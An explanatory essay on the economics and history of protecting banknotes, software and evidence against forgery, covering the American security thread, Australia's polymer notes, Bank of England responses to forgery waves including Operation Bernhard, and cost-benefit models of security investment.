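# What Makes Institutions Invest in Protection Against Forgery: Before and After Major Forgeries

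## What counts as authenticity protection, and as early or late

A shopkeeper accepts a banknote, a bank pays a check, a phone owner installs a software update and a jury considers DNA evidence, all without having seen where the item came from. Authenticity protection is everything that lets them tell a genuine item from a false one. It includes features of the item itself, such as a watermark, as well as records, legal rules and organizations that vouch for items. All of it costs money, which some institutions have spent after a damaging forgery and others before one.

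Australia invested in a more secure banknote after a major forgery. In February 1966 it issued new decimal banknotes with a metal thread and raised printing, which it believed were very hard to forge. By the end of the year, forged $10 notes were circulating in large numbers. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Brief History of Currency Counterfeiting* (2019) traces the country's polymer (plastic) notes to this forgery. The bank paid government scientists to look for a more secure note, and the first polymer note went into circulation in January 1988.

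The American security thread, a polyester strip inside the paper of a banknote, began with a forecast about color copiers. In 1985 only two companies sold them, at more than $40,000 a machine. That year a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, urged the government to start work on a new currency design "at once", with a security thread among the first features. The advice appears again in the council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). By the council's figures, counterfeits made on office copiers came to $1 million in 1990. Notes with the thread reached the public in 1991.

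### The four tasks of protection

A forgery is a false item made to pass as genuine, and how closely it resembles the original is a poor guide to the harm it does. Most people take money without looking closely, so a counterfeiter needs only a copy "good enough to pass once", as the National Academies put it in the introduction to the 1993 volume. In the 1920s the Portuguese swindler Arthur Alves Reis forged a printing contract and letters from the governor of the Bank of Portugal, but no banknotes. The London firm that held the official plates printed 580,000 notes of 500 escudos for him, worth almost 1 percent of Portugal's GDP. Inspecting the engraving could not have exposed the notes, because the forgery was in the order to print them. Protection therefore has to do more than prevent copying. Its four tasks are making the item hard to copy, letting others check it, recording its history,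 and assigning the loss when checking fails.

Currency gives the clearest examples of protection against copying. American notes were printed in green from 1861 because cameras then recorded only black and white, and in 1869 the Treasury moved to watermarked paper with bands of blue jute fiber. Such features require skills, equipment or materials that a forger cannot easily get, so they work against some forgers for some time. For this reason the 1993 committee scored resistance to copying, which stops a person who simply puts a note on a copier, separately from resistance to simulation, which stops a person willing to take an extra step, such as drawing a line where the thread should be. The committee expected professionals to imitate any single feature given enough time, so it recommended combining several.

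A feature protects nothing if nobody examines it, so ease of checking is a separate matter from resistance to copying. The American notes of series 1990 carried two new features, a thread and microprinting, that differed in how easily people could check them. BankersOnline's *NEW Currency Issued* described the thread as easy to see against the light and impossible to reproduce on a copier. Microprinting, a line of tiny letters around the portrait, came out of a copier as a solid line, but people needed a magnifier to notice the difference. The committee doubted that Americans inspected their money much and had no ready idea of what would make them start.

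A phone or laptop checks a software update without human inspection by testing its digital signature, a code that the publisher computes from the file with a secret number (the private key) and that anyone can check with a matching number (the public key). The publisher's system reduces the file m to a short fingerprint H(m), combines the fingerprint with the private key sk to produce the signature s = Sign(sk, H(m)), and sends out the file and signature together. The device computes the fingerprint again from the file it receives, then uses the public key pk to compute Verify(pk, H(m), s), which returns yes or no. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the result is no. The publisher generates the two keys as a pair, so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. It can therefore make the public key available to everyone, since forgers can use it to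 test signatures but not to make them.

A valid signature shows the device that the holder of a certain private key signed the file, but not who that holder is. A forger can generate a pair of keys and attach a famous company's name to it. A certificate authority guards against this by vouching that a public key belongs to a named party. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, describes how the signer sends its public key to the authority with a request. The authority confirms the signer's identity, then signs and returns a certificate tying the name to the key. The device can check the authority's signature because it holds a "trust anchor", generally a public-key certificate installed beforehand. A publisher doesn't need an authority if it has another trustworthy way to get its public key onto the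 device.

A valid signature shows whose key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the code is harmless or that the owner still controlled the key. Cooper and colleagues count stolen private keys, wrongly issued certificates, and the signing of malicious code among the main threats. In each case, the device checks the signature correctly and still accepts a bad file.

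Examination cannot reveal the past of some items. A cotton swab with a trace of saliva looks the same whether an officer took it at the crime scene or picked up the wrong packet in the storeroom. The swab counts as evidence because of its provenance, a verifiable record of where an item came from and what people have done to it since. Forensic laboratories call this record the chain of custody, which the trade magazine Lab Manager describes as the "verifiable, documented history" of the evidence. A missing entry does not prove that anyone altered the swab, but it means a court cannot rule out tampering.

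A liability rule, in law or in a contract, determines who bears the loss when a false item gets through. One such rule for paper checks is section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on commercial dealings that American states enact. Minnesota's version is titled *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration*. If a bookkeeper forges an employer's signature on a check and the bank pays it, the employer must review the next statement with reasonable promptness and report the forgery. An employer who doesn't generally cannot recover the money for later checks the bookkeeper forges, if the bank paid them in good faith before it was notified and after the employer had a reasonable time to read the statement (at most 30 days). If the employer proves that the bank was also careless and that this contributed substantially to the loss, the two share it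 according to their failures. After a year without a report, the employer loses the claim, however careless the bank was.

These rules give both sides a reason to check a signature, though they don't make it harder to forge. A badly designed rule can weaken that reason. Until 1921 the Commonwealth Bank, which then issued Australia's notes, paid members of the public £4 for a forged £5 note. The Reserve Bank of Australia believes this encouraged forgers, and counterfeits there are now worthless. Somalia shows what happens when nobody guarantees an item. For two decades after 1991 it had no government to refuse false shillings. People accepted easily recognizable fakes at face value, and a note's value fell to the few cents it cost to print.

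### Why DNA standards belong here

The rules for DNA laboratories guard mostly against error and misconduct, and only marginally against forgery. In the United States, the DNA Identification Act of 1994 called for an expert panel, and on its advice the director of the FBI issued the first quality assurance standards in October 1998. A working group of scientists, SWGDAM, now recommends revisions, and the current version took effect in July 2025. SWGDAM's *The Guidance Document for the FBI Quality Assurance Standards* (2025) explains that laboratories must validate a method before relying on it, review every case file, undergo audits, and have their analysts take proficiency tests on samples whose DNA type is known to someone else. These steps catch a contaminated tube, a misread result or an analyst who cuts corners. Only the provisions on laboratory security and evidence handling would also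 hinder someone trying to plant or swap a sample.

They belong in the comparison because a court, like the shopkeeper, cannot tell a sound DNA result from an unsound one by looking at the report. It depends on records and outside tests that someone has to pay for. Laboratories also have an incentive to comply, since they must show that they meet the standards to get federal grants or a place in the national DNA database. Congress started the process, which makes DNA a useful case of investment under outside pressure.

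The one real difference is that a forger, unlike contamination, studies a safeguard and looks for a way around it. A safeguard against honest mistakes will therefore probably last longer than a banknote feature, so false results and contaminated samples should be counted separately from forgeries. The event used to date a DNA case is a false result or an act of misconduct serious enough to bring a public response.

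### Dating a case

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a precedent for sorting cases by date. For it, experts on environmental and health hazards had to identify when the early warnings came and analyze how people used or failed to use the information. A case of authenticity protection needs four dates: the first warning, the first major forgery, the decision to adopt the protection, and its entry into general use.

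The first warning is the earliest dated statement, from someone with grounds for it, that a particular kind of forgery has become possible or soon will. The first warning that copiers threatened the dollar dates to 1983, when the Federal Reserve Board and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the notes, began sponsoring studies of the threat. An expert recommendation is also only a warning. The National Research Council recommended a redesign in 1985 and had to repeat the recommendation in 1987. The decision comes when an institution commits itself to the protection. The trigger is whatever led the institution to fund protection against a known weakness, whether an event, a forecast, a court ruling or a rule.

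A major forgery is a forgery, or a wave of them, large enough to bring a public response from the institution that issues or relies on the item. For currency, size is usually measured in parts per million (ppm), the number of counterfeits found in a year per million genuine notes in circulation. Australia was at around 10 ppm in 2019, while Britain's old round £1 coin, measured the same way, was at 20,000 to 30,000 ppm. Size alone is a poor threshold because nobody knows it at the time. Police put the Australian forgeries of 1966 at $1 million, or several thousand ppm, but by 1974 the authorities had found and removed only $119,720, about an eighth of that. The public response is easier to date. In December 1967 the government announced a $10,000 reward for information on future counterfeiters and assigned federal police to counterfeiting full time. These measures were separate from the new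 banknote, which matters because if adopting a protection could itself count as the public response, every adoption that followed a forgery, however small, would be late by definition.

A protection is in general use when most of the items in circulation carry it, which can be years after the first one does. The lead time is the time from decision to general use. In mid-1993, two years after the American thread appeared, only about half of $50 and $100 notes had it, and the National Research Council's committee expected the thread to be effective only once most notes had it and the public knew to look for it. Australia issued its first polymer note in 1988, but its first full polymer series came out between 1992 and 1996, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *History of Banknotes*.

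Adoption is early if the decision came before a major forgery of the kind the protection guards against, and late if it came in response to one. Small disagreements over dates seldom change the label. The Reserve Bank says the forged $10 notes appeared in late 1966, citing a newspaper of December 26, while the University of Melbourne's *Historical Note* on the polymer project gives May 1967. Both dates are before April 1968, when the bank began working with scientists at CSIRO, the national research agency.

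The choice of event matters much more. The polymer note is late if measured against the $10 forgeries but early if measured against copier forgery. According to the University of Melbourne chronology, the Reserve Bank of Australia was worrying in 1967 about color photocopiers, which were about to come onto the market, and the bank's museum guide, *The Reinvention of Banknotes*, credits the spread of copying technology with driving the research forward. The American thread changes from early to late if the major forgery is taken to be the long rise in counterfeiting. While the notes still had their 1929 design, the director of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing told the Los Angeles Times, for *U.S. Tests New Ways to Trip Up Counterfeiters*, that counterfeiting had been rising steadily for three decades. The newspaper reported that the amount put into circulation had grown from a few thousand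 dollars in the early 1960s to more than $7 million in the latest year.

Most disputes over whether a protection is early or late can be settled by counting only forgeries of the kind it guards against. The United States Secret Service's *Design Features for Series 1990-1995 Issued Currency* attributes the thread to advances in color copiers, so only copier forgery counts, and the thread is early. According to CSIRO's *Polymer banknotes*, the bank asked Australian scientists for help against forgeries already in circulation, and they set out to put something in the note that a forger could not photograph and turn into a printing plate. The polymer note is therefore late, though fear of copiers was also a trigger.

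## The cost of protection weighed against the loss from forgery

An institution can adopt a protection early and waste its money, or adopt it late because it was not worth buying sooner. The basic test is whether the protection costs less than the forgery it prevents. An institution should adopt it when

C < s × r × L

C is the yearly cost of the protection, and L is the yearly loss from forgery without it. The fraction r is the share of that loss the protection would prevent, so r × L is the loss avoided. The fraction s is the share of the avoided loss that the institution would otherwise bear itself or, where the loss falls on others, chooses to count.

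### The break-even rate

Take an issuer with one billion $20 notes in circulation and a new security feature that adds 2 cents to the cost of each note. If a note lasts five years, the issuer replaces 200 million notes a year, and the feature costs $4 million a year. Each 1 ppm of counterfeiting means 1,000 fake notes a year, which cost the public $20,000. If the feature stops every counterfeit and the issuer counts the whole loss (r and s both equal 1), the feature pays for itself at 200 ppm. In general, the break-even rate in ppm is

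1,000,000 × c ÷ (r × s × T × F)

where c is the extra cost per note, T is the life of a note in years and F is its face value. The number of notes drops out because it multiplies the cost and the loss alike.

These figures are simplified but not far from American ones. The Federal Reserve's *How much does it cost to produce currency and coin?* (2025) puts the variable cost of printing a $20 note at 7.3 cents, so the feature would raise that cost by about a quarter. The U.S. Currency Education Program's *Lifespan Data* puts the note's life at 11.1 years, which more than halves the break-even rate. Development costs raise the rate. The Bank of Canada reportedly spent close to C$20 million developing its polymer notes, according to *The Social Costs of Currency Counterfeiting* (2015), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper. Such costs don't grow with the number of notes, so they add more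 per note for a small issuer.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate (ppm) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Notes last 11.1 years | 90 |
| The feature stops only half of counterfeits | 400 |
| Development costs $20 million, spread over ten years | 300 |
| The same development cost, but ten billion notes | 210 |
| The issuer counts only a tenth of the public's loss | 2,000 |

Most measured rates are below 200 ppm. In 2013 the rate was 16 ppm in Australia, 29 in Canada, 46 in the euro area, 98 in Mexico and 230 in the United Kingdom. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) gives an average of 72 ppm for the American $20 note from 1990 to 2007. On these rates alone, only the British notes would justify the feature in the example.

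Nobody observes L, the loss that would occur without the new protection. A low counterfeiting rate may mean that forgery is a small problem or that existing features are working. Canada's experience suggests that losses with and without protection can differ greatly. It introduced multicolored notes one denomination at a time between 1970 and 1976, and Quercioli and Smith report that counterfeits found in circulation then fell by 93 to 99 percent from their peak, depending on the note. The effect was temporary, so an issuer can't assume that r will stay at its initial level.

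Issuers estimate r by forging their own notes. Reid's *Countering Counterfeiting* describes how central banks and their suppliers have analysts make simulated counterfeits in a laboratory, guided by forensic examination of real counterfeits. This shows how well today's forgers could copy a security feature, but it is less informative about forgers with equipment that doesn't exist yet.

### When holders bear the loss

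Whoever holds a fake note when it is detected bears the loss. A small grocer with a profit margin of 1 percent has to sell C$5,000 of goods to recover from one fake C$50 note. The issuer, which chooses the security features, loses nothing, so on its own accounts s is zero and no rate of counterfeiting would justify spending the 2 cents. Check and card liability rules change s directly by moving losses onto or off the institution that chooses the protection.

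Counterfeiting can also reduce an issuer's seigniorage, the interest it earns on notes in circulation minus the cost of producing and distributing them. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the $20 billion of notes in the example earn $800 million a year. If counterfeiting led people to hold half a percent fewer notes, the issuer would lose $4 million a year, the same as the cost of the feature. An issuer indifferent to the public's losses would still buy the feature if it expected counterfeiting to reduce demand by more than half a percent.

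There is also a question of what belongs in L. A fake note moves wealth from its last holder to the counterfeiter, and economists don't count a transfer as a loss to society. They do count the time people spend checking notes, the cost of policing, and the extra cost when people abandon cash for more expensive ways to pay. A government that applied this strictly would leave the face value of the fakes out of L.

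The Reserve Bank's researchers tried to measure the last of them. They used a statistical model that traces how several series move after an unexpected change in one of them. After a rise in counterfeiting, Australians held fewer banknotes, more bank deposits and more credit card debt. Using these results and data on what each kind of payment costs, *The Social Costs of Currency Counterfeiting* estimates that about A$140,000 of additional counterfeiting over ten years leads to A$7.0 million in social costs, or 50 times the value of the fakes. If that ratio held in the example, the break-even rate would fall from 200 ppm to 4 ppm, a quarter of Australia's rate in 2013.

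The ratio is unreliable. The researchers warn of substantial statistical uncertainty, and the result depends on cash being cheaper for society than cards, as Australian studies of the time found for an average-sized payment. But the direction of the result is plausible, because confidence depends on how much counterfeiting people think there is. Heavy press coverage can lower confidence even when there are few fakes. *Confidence in Australian banknotes*, which drew on Reserve Bank surveys since 2010, found that people who had come across a counterfeit rated the risk significantly higher.

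### Lead time and the value of waiting

The formula assumes that an institution can have protection immediately. If a protection takes eight years to reach general use, the institution must start eight years before the threat arrives. Mosca's inequality, a planning rule for replacing cryptography, uses the same kind of subtraction. If a new copying technology raised counterfeiting in the example to 1,000 ppm, or $20 million a year, an issuer that started only when the fakes appeared would leave its public exposed for eight years, with losses of up to $160 million.

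Real lead times can be longer. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *currency redesign* page gives a schedule, in development since 2011, with new notes planned for 2026 ($10), 2028 ($50), 2030 ($20), 2032 ($5) and 2034 ($100). The first new notes would reach the public 15 to 23 years after 2011, and general use would come later.

An issuer that starts early is acting on a forecast, which may be wrong. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply the loss by the probability that the threat arrives. A 20 percent chance of 1,000 ppm then counts the same as a certain 200 ppm, and the issuer in the example should be indifferent. But this leaves out a third choice, which is to wait, since better features may appear and the threat may not arrive.

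An issuer can gain by waiting to develop a security feature if it will soon learn whether the threat is real. Suppose that development costs $60 million, which the issuer can't get back, and that the threat has an even chance of arriving. If it arrives, the feature saves $16 million a year after running costs for ten years, until a new series replaces the notes at a fixed date. Starting now gives an expected gain of $20 million (half of $160 million, minus the $60 million cost). If the issuer instead waits a year to find out whether the threat is real, half the time it spends nothing. The other half it loses a year's savings but still gains $84 million, so the expected gain is $42 million. If finding out takes five years, the expected gain from waiting falls to $10 million, and the issuer should start now.

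McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, simulated this effect for business investment in general. With reasonable parameters, a firm might do best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. For the $20 note, that would raise the break-even rate to 400 ppm.

Long lead times weaken the case for waiting, because late news is less useful to someone who needs years to act on it. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, a theoretical paper, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short, but that when the lag is long enough, more uncertainty can lower the profit a firm should require before investing. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that when the lag is long enough and the future is not discounted, the best plan is the same with or without uncertainty. Neither paper deals with forgery, but both apply fairly directly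 to banknotes. An issuer that needs ten years to change its notes has much less reason to demand benefits of twice the cost than one that can change them in a year.

Institutions sometimes have to wait for better protection, as with the American $20 note. Coin World's *Next $20 note may not be issued until 2028* reported an official explanation that the redesign needed more robust features for the public to check, and that these had to be possible to manufacture in high volume and work flawlessly in daily commerce. The planned issue date has since moved to 2030.

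### How counterfeiters and the public respond

The counterfeiting rate, which the issuer has so far taken as given, depends partly on the note itself, because counterfeiters look at it before deciding whether to forge it. Lengwiler's *A model of money counterfeits* (1997) treats the choice of security as a game between a central bank and one counterfeiter. The bank picks the design that minimizes the cost of printing plus the public's expected loss, so s equals 1 by assumption. The counterfeiter maximizes the expected return. The result is either no counterfeiting or a great deal, depending on factors such as the note's face value.

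If counterfeiting responded to better security in sudden jumps, the break-even formula would mislead, since a slightly better feature could remove nearly all counterfeiting at one point and almost none at another. The collapse of counterfeiting in Canada looks a little like such a jump, but the rest of the evidence fits less well. American counterfeiting rates for 1990 to 2007 ranged from 2 parts per million for the $1 note to 81 for the $100, with the $5 at 19, which looks more like a gradual increase than a jump.

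Quercioli and Smith's model can produce a gradient because it includes the people who handle the notes. Counterfeiters decide whether to forge and how good a fake to make, and everyone else decides how hard to look before accepting a note. Someone who accepts a note loses money only if it is fake, the recipient misses this, and the next person catches it. The expected loss is therefore

κ × (1 − v) × δ × F

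where κ is the share of notes offered that are fake, v is the chance of spotting a fake on receiving it, δ is the chance that the fake comes to light at the next exchange, and F is the face value. People look harder until a little more effort costs as much as it saves.

Anyone can take up counterfeiting, so new forgers enter until profits fall to zero. At that point the face value of the notes a forger gets into circulation just covers the cost of making them plus the expected legal penalty. This determines how well the public must be checking, and the amount of counterfeiting settles at whatever level makes that much checking worthwhile. As a result, the rate at which people find fakes, per transaction, equals the cost of a little more checking divided by the face value of the note. Quercioli and Smith estimate that this checking cost is highest for the $100 note, at around a quarter of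 a cent.

Several predictions follow. Counterfeiting should disappear on notes worth too little to justify the forger's risk, and become less common on very high-value notes, which people check carefully. Harsher penalties should reduce counterfeiting, but people should then check less. A feature that makes checking easier should reduce both counterfeiting and the effort people spend on checking. The break-even formula counts only the reduction in counterfeiting, so it undervalues features that the public can check at a glance.

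Quercioli and Smith compared the model with Secret Service records of about 8.5 million counterfeits found in circulation and 5.6 million seized beforehand, from 1995 to 2004, along with other data. Much of the data fits the model. The model predicts that counterfeiting rates decline at high values, and the rate for the 500-euro note was less than a tenth of the rate for the 200-euro note. As scanners and color printers made forgery cheaper, the share of counterfeit money seized before circulation fell from about 90 percent in 1970–1985 to about 20 percent in 2000–2007, as the model also predicts. The American data don't show the decline at high values, however, perhaps because the largest note is only $100. Quercioli and Smith also built the model to explain patterns they had already identified, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

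Quercioli and Smith also checked their model against counterfeits that commercial banks had missed and sent on to the Federal Reserve. The model implies that people barely look at low-denomination notes, so crude fakes of them should get surprisingly far. The Federal Reserve did find proportionately more of the missed counterfeits among low denominations. The $100 note was an exception, which Quercioli and Smith attribute to banks having more trouble with very good fakes.

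### How much protection to buy

An issuer usually either adopts a security feature or doesn't, but a firm can spend any amount on computer security and has to decide where to stop. Gordon and Loeb (2002) gave the best-known answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, spending lowers the probability of a breach, with each dollar lowering it by less than the one before. The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces its expected loss from a breach by exactly one dollar.

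Suppose that the expected loss, E, is $20 million and that spending z million dollars reduces it to 20 ÷ (1 + 0.2z). The best amount to spend is $5 million, which halves the expected loss to $10 million, for a total cost of $15 million. Spending $10 million would reduce the loss to $6.7 million but raise the total to $16.7 million. The best spending in this example is a quarter of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to loss, it never exceeds 1/e of that loss, or about 37 percent. They also found that with some curves a firm should spend little on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much.

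Researchers have disputed whether 37 percent is a general limit. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but make the optimal spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition raises the figure to nearly 100 percent. However, *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with a 2012 proof that the limit holds in full generality.

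The 37 percent limit holds whenever each further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the last one, or a smaller percentage, as in both of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves. In Willemson's examples, the percentage grows until a finite sum removes all the risk. A banknote feature that stops all copying is closer to Willemson's case, so the limit is no reason to reject a feature that costs half the loss it would prevent.

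The model's other assumptions are also hard to carry over to forgery. Gordon and Loeb considered a single period and a single threat, whose probability the firm cannot change, whereas forgers choose their targets partly by how well protected they are. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops the assumption of a constant threat and lets attacks come in bursts. The firm in the original model also counts only its own losses. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* describes a later extension that includes losses to others, in which the best spending for society rises by at most 37 percent of those losses. Many empirical studies conclude that organizations of all kinds spend too little. Gordon and Loeb also assumed a firm that is indifferent to risk, and they excluded catastrophic losses and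 the protection of public assets, which include national currencies.

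## Currency changed after a wave of forgery

Britain and Australia changed their money after major forgeries, but slowly. The new note or coin came from three to more than twenty years after the forgeries began. In the earliest case, the issuer never adopted a new design.

### Britain's small notes, 1797–1821

In February 1797, while Britain was at war with France and people were rushing to withdraw gold, the government ordered the Bank of England to stop exchanging its notes for gold. The Bank issued its first £1 and £2 notes to replace coin. Its printers had been making about 2,000 notes a day, but by 1800, according to the Bank, they were making about 15,000 of the small notes alone. The London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007) describes the new notes as poor in quality and easy to forge. Many of the people who passed the forgeries were handling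 paper money for the first time.

Forged notes began coming back to the Bank's cashiers within weeks. *The Search for the Inimitable Note*, a specialist's account, puts the forgeries discovered in 1801 at more than £15,500 and those of 1817 at more than £37,000. The 1817 forgeries were about 1,300 ppm by value of a total issue of over £28 million, and the rate for the small notes was probably higher.

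The Bank's main response was to prosecute. Forging a note or knowingly passing one carried the death penalty, and between 1797 and 1821 the Bank prosecuted more than 2,000 people. In 1801 Parliament passed a law, drafted by the Bank's solicitors, that made knowingly possessing forged notes a lesser crime, punishable by fourteen years' transportation, in practice to Australia. The Bank often dropped the capital charge against people who pleaded guilty to the lesser one. *The Search for the Inimitable Note* puts the number hanged by 1818 at 313, but any total is uncertain because the Bank chose not to count executions. McGowen (2007), in *Managing the Gallows*, found thorough statistics on trials in the Bank's archives but none on executions, and thinks the Bank wanted to avoid the accusation that it decided who died.

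Meanwhile the Bank was looking for a better note, and its own engraver tested proposals by trying to copy them. In 1797 Alexander Tilloch, a London printer, offered a cross-hatched design that he said nobody could copy from a copper plate, but the engraver copied it. In 1801 the Bank obtained the sole right to a wavy-line watermark, and McGowen notes that a few early improvements reduced forgery for a time. The Bank considered 37 more ideas between 1802 and 1809 and found none suitable. The Bank of England's *Inimitable notes* describes the Inimitable Note competition, in which craftsmen competed from 1817 to design a note that nobody could copy.

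In 1818 the government appointed a commission to look for a remedy. Its first report, printed in January 1819 in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, was discouraging. The commissioners reviewed 108 plans that the Bank had already rejected and agreed with every rejection. After also considering proposals from about 70 other people, they found nine that deserved closer study and one worth a trial. The Bank needed at least fifty printing plates to keep up the supply of small notes, and the notes from all of them had to look the same, which ruled out many ingenious designs. Engravers with ordinary tools quickly made good copies of other designs. The commissioners also feared that a distinctive mark would do harm if forgers could copy it, because people would learn to look for the mark and stop checking the rest of the note.

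They also complained that the public accepted "very miserable imitations". Sir James Mackintosh, whose motion in Parliament had led to the inquiry, found this astonishing. According to Hansard, he argued on January 28, 1819, that any solution had to allow for public carelessness, so a design was useless unless people could check it at a hasty glance. He concluded that the only real remedy was to return to gold and do without the small notes.

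The plan on trial came from Augustus Applegath, an engineer, and his partner Edward Cowper. They printed both sides of the note from a single plate, in as many as five colors, so that the back was an exact mirror image of the front. The press turned twice for each sheet, first without paper to leave the design on a leather pad, then with paper to print the front from the plate and the back from the pad. A forger who printed the two sides separately would have to line them up by hand. The Bank advanced the partners £1,200 and gave them a workshop with a steam engine in its own building. In February 1821, according to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer still could not say when the notes would be ready. On September 13 the Bank's new engraver produced a copy that satisfied the Bank's committee, and the project ended.

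By then the Bank was phasing out its small notes. It resumed payment in gold in 1821 and stopped issuing notes below £5, without having adopted a new design in 24 years. Forgery largely stopped once the notes were gone. McGowen reports that the Bank stopped bringing possession charges in 1821, and brought only five more, in 1826 and 1829, after a brief reissue of £1 notes during a financial crisis.

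The Bank may have set its standard too high. It tested whether a skilled engraver could make one good copy, which is a poor guide to what it would cost a criminal to make thousands. John Curwen, a member of Parliament, made roughly this point in February 1821. According to Hansard, he accepted that any note could be copied but thought forgery might be made too expensive and difficult to be worth attempting. In the Bank's defense, the commissioners believed that most of the forged notes came from a few plates made by skilled men with plenty of capital, who were the most likely to get past a design that was merely difficult to copy.

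### Operation Bernhard and the metal thread

Britain added a metal thread to its banknotes in anticipation of forgery. Before the Second World War, the Bank of England considered what would happen if an enemy dropped forged notes from the air to destroy confidence in the currency. The Bank proposed, probably in June 1939, that if war came it would print the £1 and 10-shilling notes in new colors on paper with a metallic thread. The Treasury agreed, and the new notes entered circulation at the end of March 1940, about nine months after the proposal. The fullest account is *Bank Notes*, a chapter of Osborne and Allport's *War History of the Bank of England*, which two of the Bank's officials compiled between 1943 and 1950.

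Cost was a second reason for the thread. The Bank of England wanted to print by lithography, which used less labor and machinery than engraved plates but gave a flatter image that was easier to imitate. By the Bank's account, only the thread made up for this loss of security.

The Bank adopted the thread before any German forgery had reached the Bank. According to the National Archives, Hitler gave the order in early 1940 to forge British notes and drop them from aircraft, so the forecast was correct, including the use of aircraft.

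The Germans then changed their plan and, in what became Operation Bernhard, had prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp near Berlin forge notes that Germany used to pay for wartime supplies from neutral countries. The prisoners copied the £5, £10, £20 and £50 notes, which the Bank still printed in black on white hand-made paper without a security thread. The £5 design dated from 1855.

The war history dates the Bank's receipt of the first of the dangerous forgeries, nine £10 notes from Tangier, to September 21, 1942. The Bank of England's museum gives the year as 1943 and says a clerk caught the first one because the Bank had already paid a note with the same number. The war history's date is probably more reliable, since its compilers wrote within a few years of the events. The Bank concluded that the forgers had machinery comparable to its own. At first it could detect the notes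 only by the feel of the paper, and then by ultraviolet light, under which genuine paper glowed differently. Swiss banks soon held many of the fakes and asked how to recognize them. The Bank did not normally publicize the defects in forgeries, so the Swiss banks often had to send suspect notes to London.

The number of forgeries that reached the Bank was a poor guide to how many existed. The Bank received 32 forged £5 notes in 1942, 400 in 1943, 458 in 1944 and 15,544 in 1945. On March 29, 1945, according to Hansard (1945), the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the number received was "insignificant", which was defensible on the figures to the end of 1944. But German production records found after the war showed almost 9 million forged notes with a face value of £134.6 million. British investigators estimated that about £10.4 million had gone into circulation, mostly abroad.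 That was more than a tenth of the value of genuine notes in the four forged denominations, about £89 million of which were in circulation at the end of 1942. The BBC's *Nazi forged bank notes hit sterling confidence, MI5 files show* describes one way the fakes reached Britain after the Allied landings in France in June 1944. Allied soldiers sold army stores on the black market for francs, then used the francs to buy sterling notes at a discount.

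The Bank of England spent eight years on a better series of notes, known as the Houblon notes after its first governor, whose portrait they carried, but never issued them. The Bank's *The banknote that never was* says it thought there were too few counterfeits to justify the expense.

In July 1942, two months before the Tangier notes arrived, a committee of the Bank proposed ending all notes above £5. The dates therefore don't support the further claim by the Bank's museum that the Bank withdrew these notes in response to Operation Bernhard. The committee's main reason was that postal censorship would probably end after the war, making it easier to send banknotes abroad in breach of exchange controls. The war history lists forgery among the secondary reasons, along with the black market and tax evasion. A historian at the National Archives reached much the same conclusion from Treasury files.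 The Bank stopped issuing the high notes in April 1943, and they ceased to be legal tender in the spring of 1945.

The £5 note is a clear case of late adoption. In the autumn of 1944, when the forgeries had become very hard to detect, the Bank prepared a new note with a metal thread. The thin hand-made paper could not hold a thread, so the Bank switched to a different paper. Its printers also wanted to print the main design in color, but the Bank was too attached to the old note to agree. The new note went into circulation toward the end of 1945, about a year after the decision and three years after the Tangier notes.

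That was too late to protect the reputation of the old notes abroad. MI5, the British security service, reported in 1945 that nobody in neutral Europe would accept a Bank of England note except at a large discount. The Bank brought back the £10 note in 1964, the £20 in 1970 and the £50 in 1981, all in more colorful designs that were much harder to counterfeit.

The thread's effect on the small notes is harder to judge. The Bank received 161 forged £1 notes in 1939, 24 in 1942 and 2,002 in 1945. The decline began in 1941, and the war history attributes it to wartime controls on people and labor, which made forgers' work harder. The Bank may also have missed some forgeries, because it stopped examining every small note paid in from June 1942 until November 1946. One forger in the Manchester area made most of the later fakes. He did not try to imitate the thread when he copied the threaded £1,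 so anyone who held his note to the light could have detected the forgery.

### Australia's $10 note and the move to polymer

Australia's history of adopting protection late goes back to 1921, when forged £1 and £5 notes reached an estimated rate of hundreds per million notes. Thomas Harrison, who was in charge of printing the country's notes, was not surprised. He had often complained about the designs, which he called "glorified jam labels", and wanted an engraved portrait on them. Later series typically had at least one, apparently because of the forgeries rather than his complaints.

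The 1966 forgeries were a bigger shock because the new decimal notes were supposed to be very secure. The fakes became known as "Times Bakery" notes, after a building in the $10 design. On the fakes, the building's horizontal lines didn't quite meet its vertical edge. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, a shop assistant grew suspicious of a note, wrote down the customer's license plate and called the police. The customer, who didn't know the note was forged, was the sister-in-law of one of the leading counterfeiters. Police charged ten people in 1967, five of them from one family, and seven went to prison.

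The arrests ended the wave, although some of the notes were still turning up in 1977. The police had greatly overestimated the number of forgeries, as the Bank of England had during the war. The Bank estimated from serial numbers that the Germans had printed more than 15 million notes, but German records showed 9 million.

Polymer was meant to defeat forgers who worked from a photograph. A photograph or color copy records a note from only one angle, and the forger prints that view on an opaque sheet. A plastic note can have a clear window, which ink on paper cannot reproduce. It can also carry a pattern of very fine ridges that changes appearance when the holder tilts the note. Paper is a poor base for such a pattern because it is rough and creases, so a forger has to find a suitable film and inks that stick to it.

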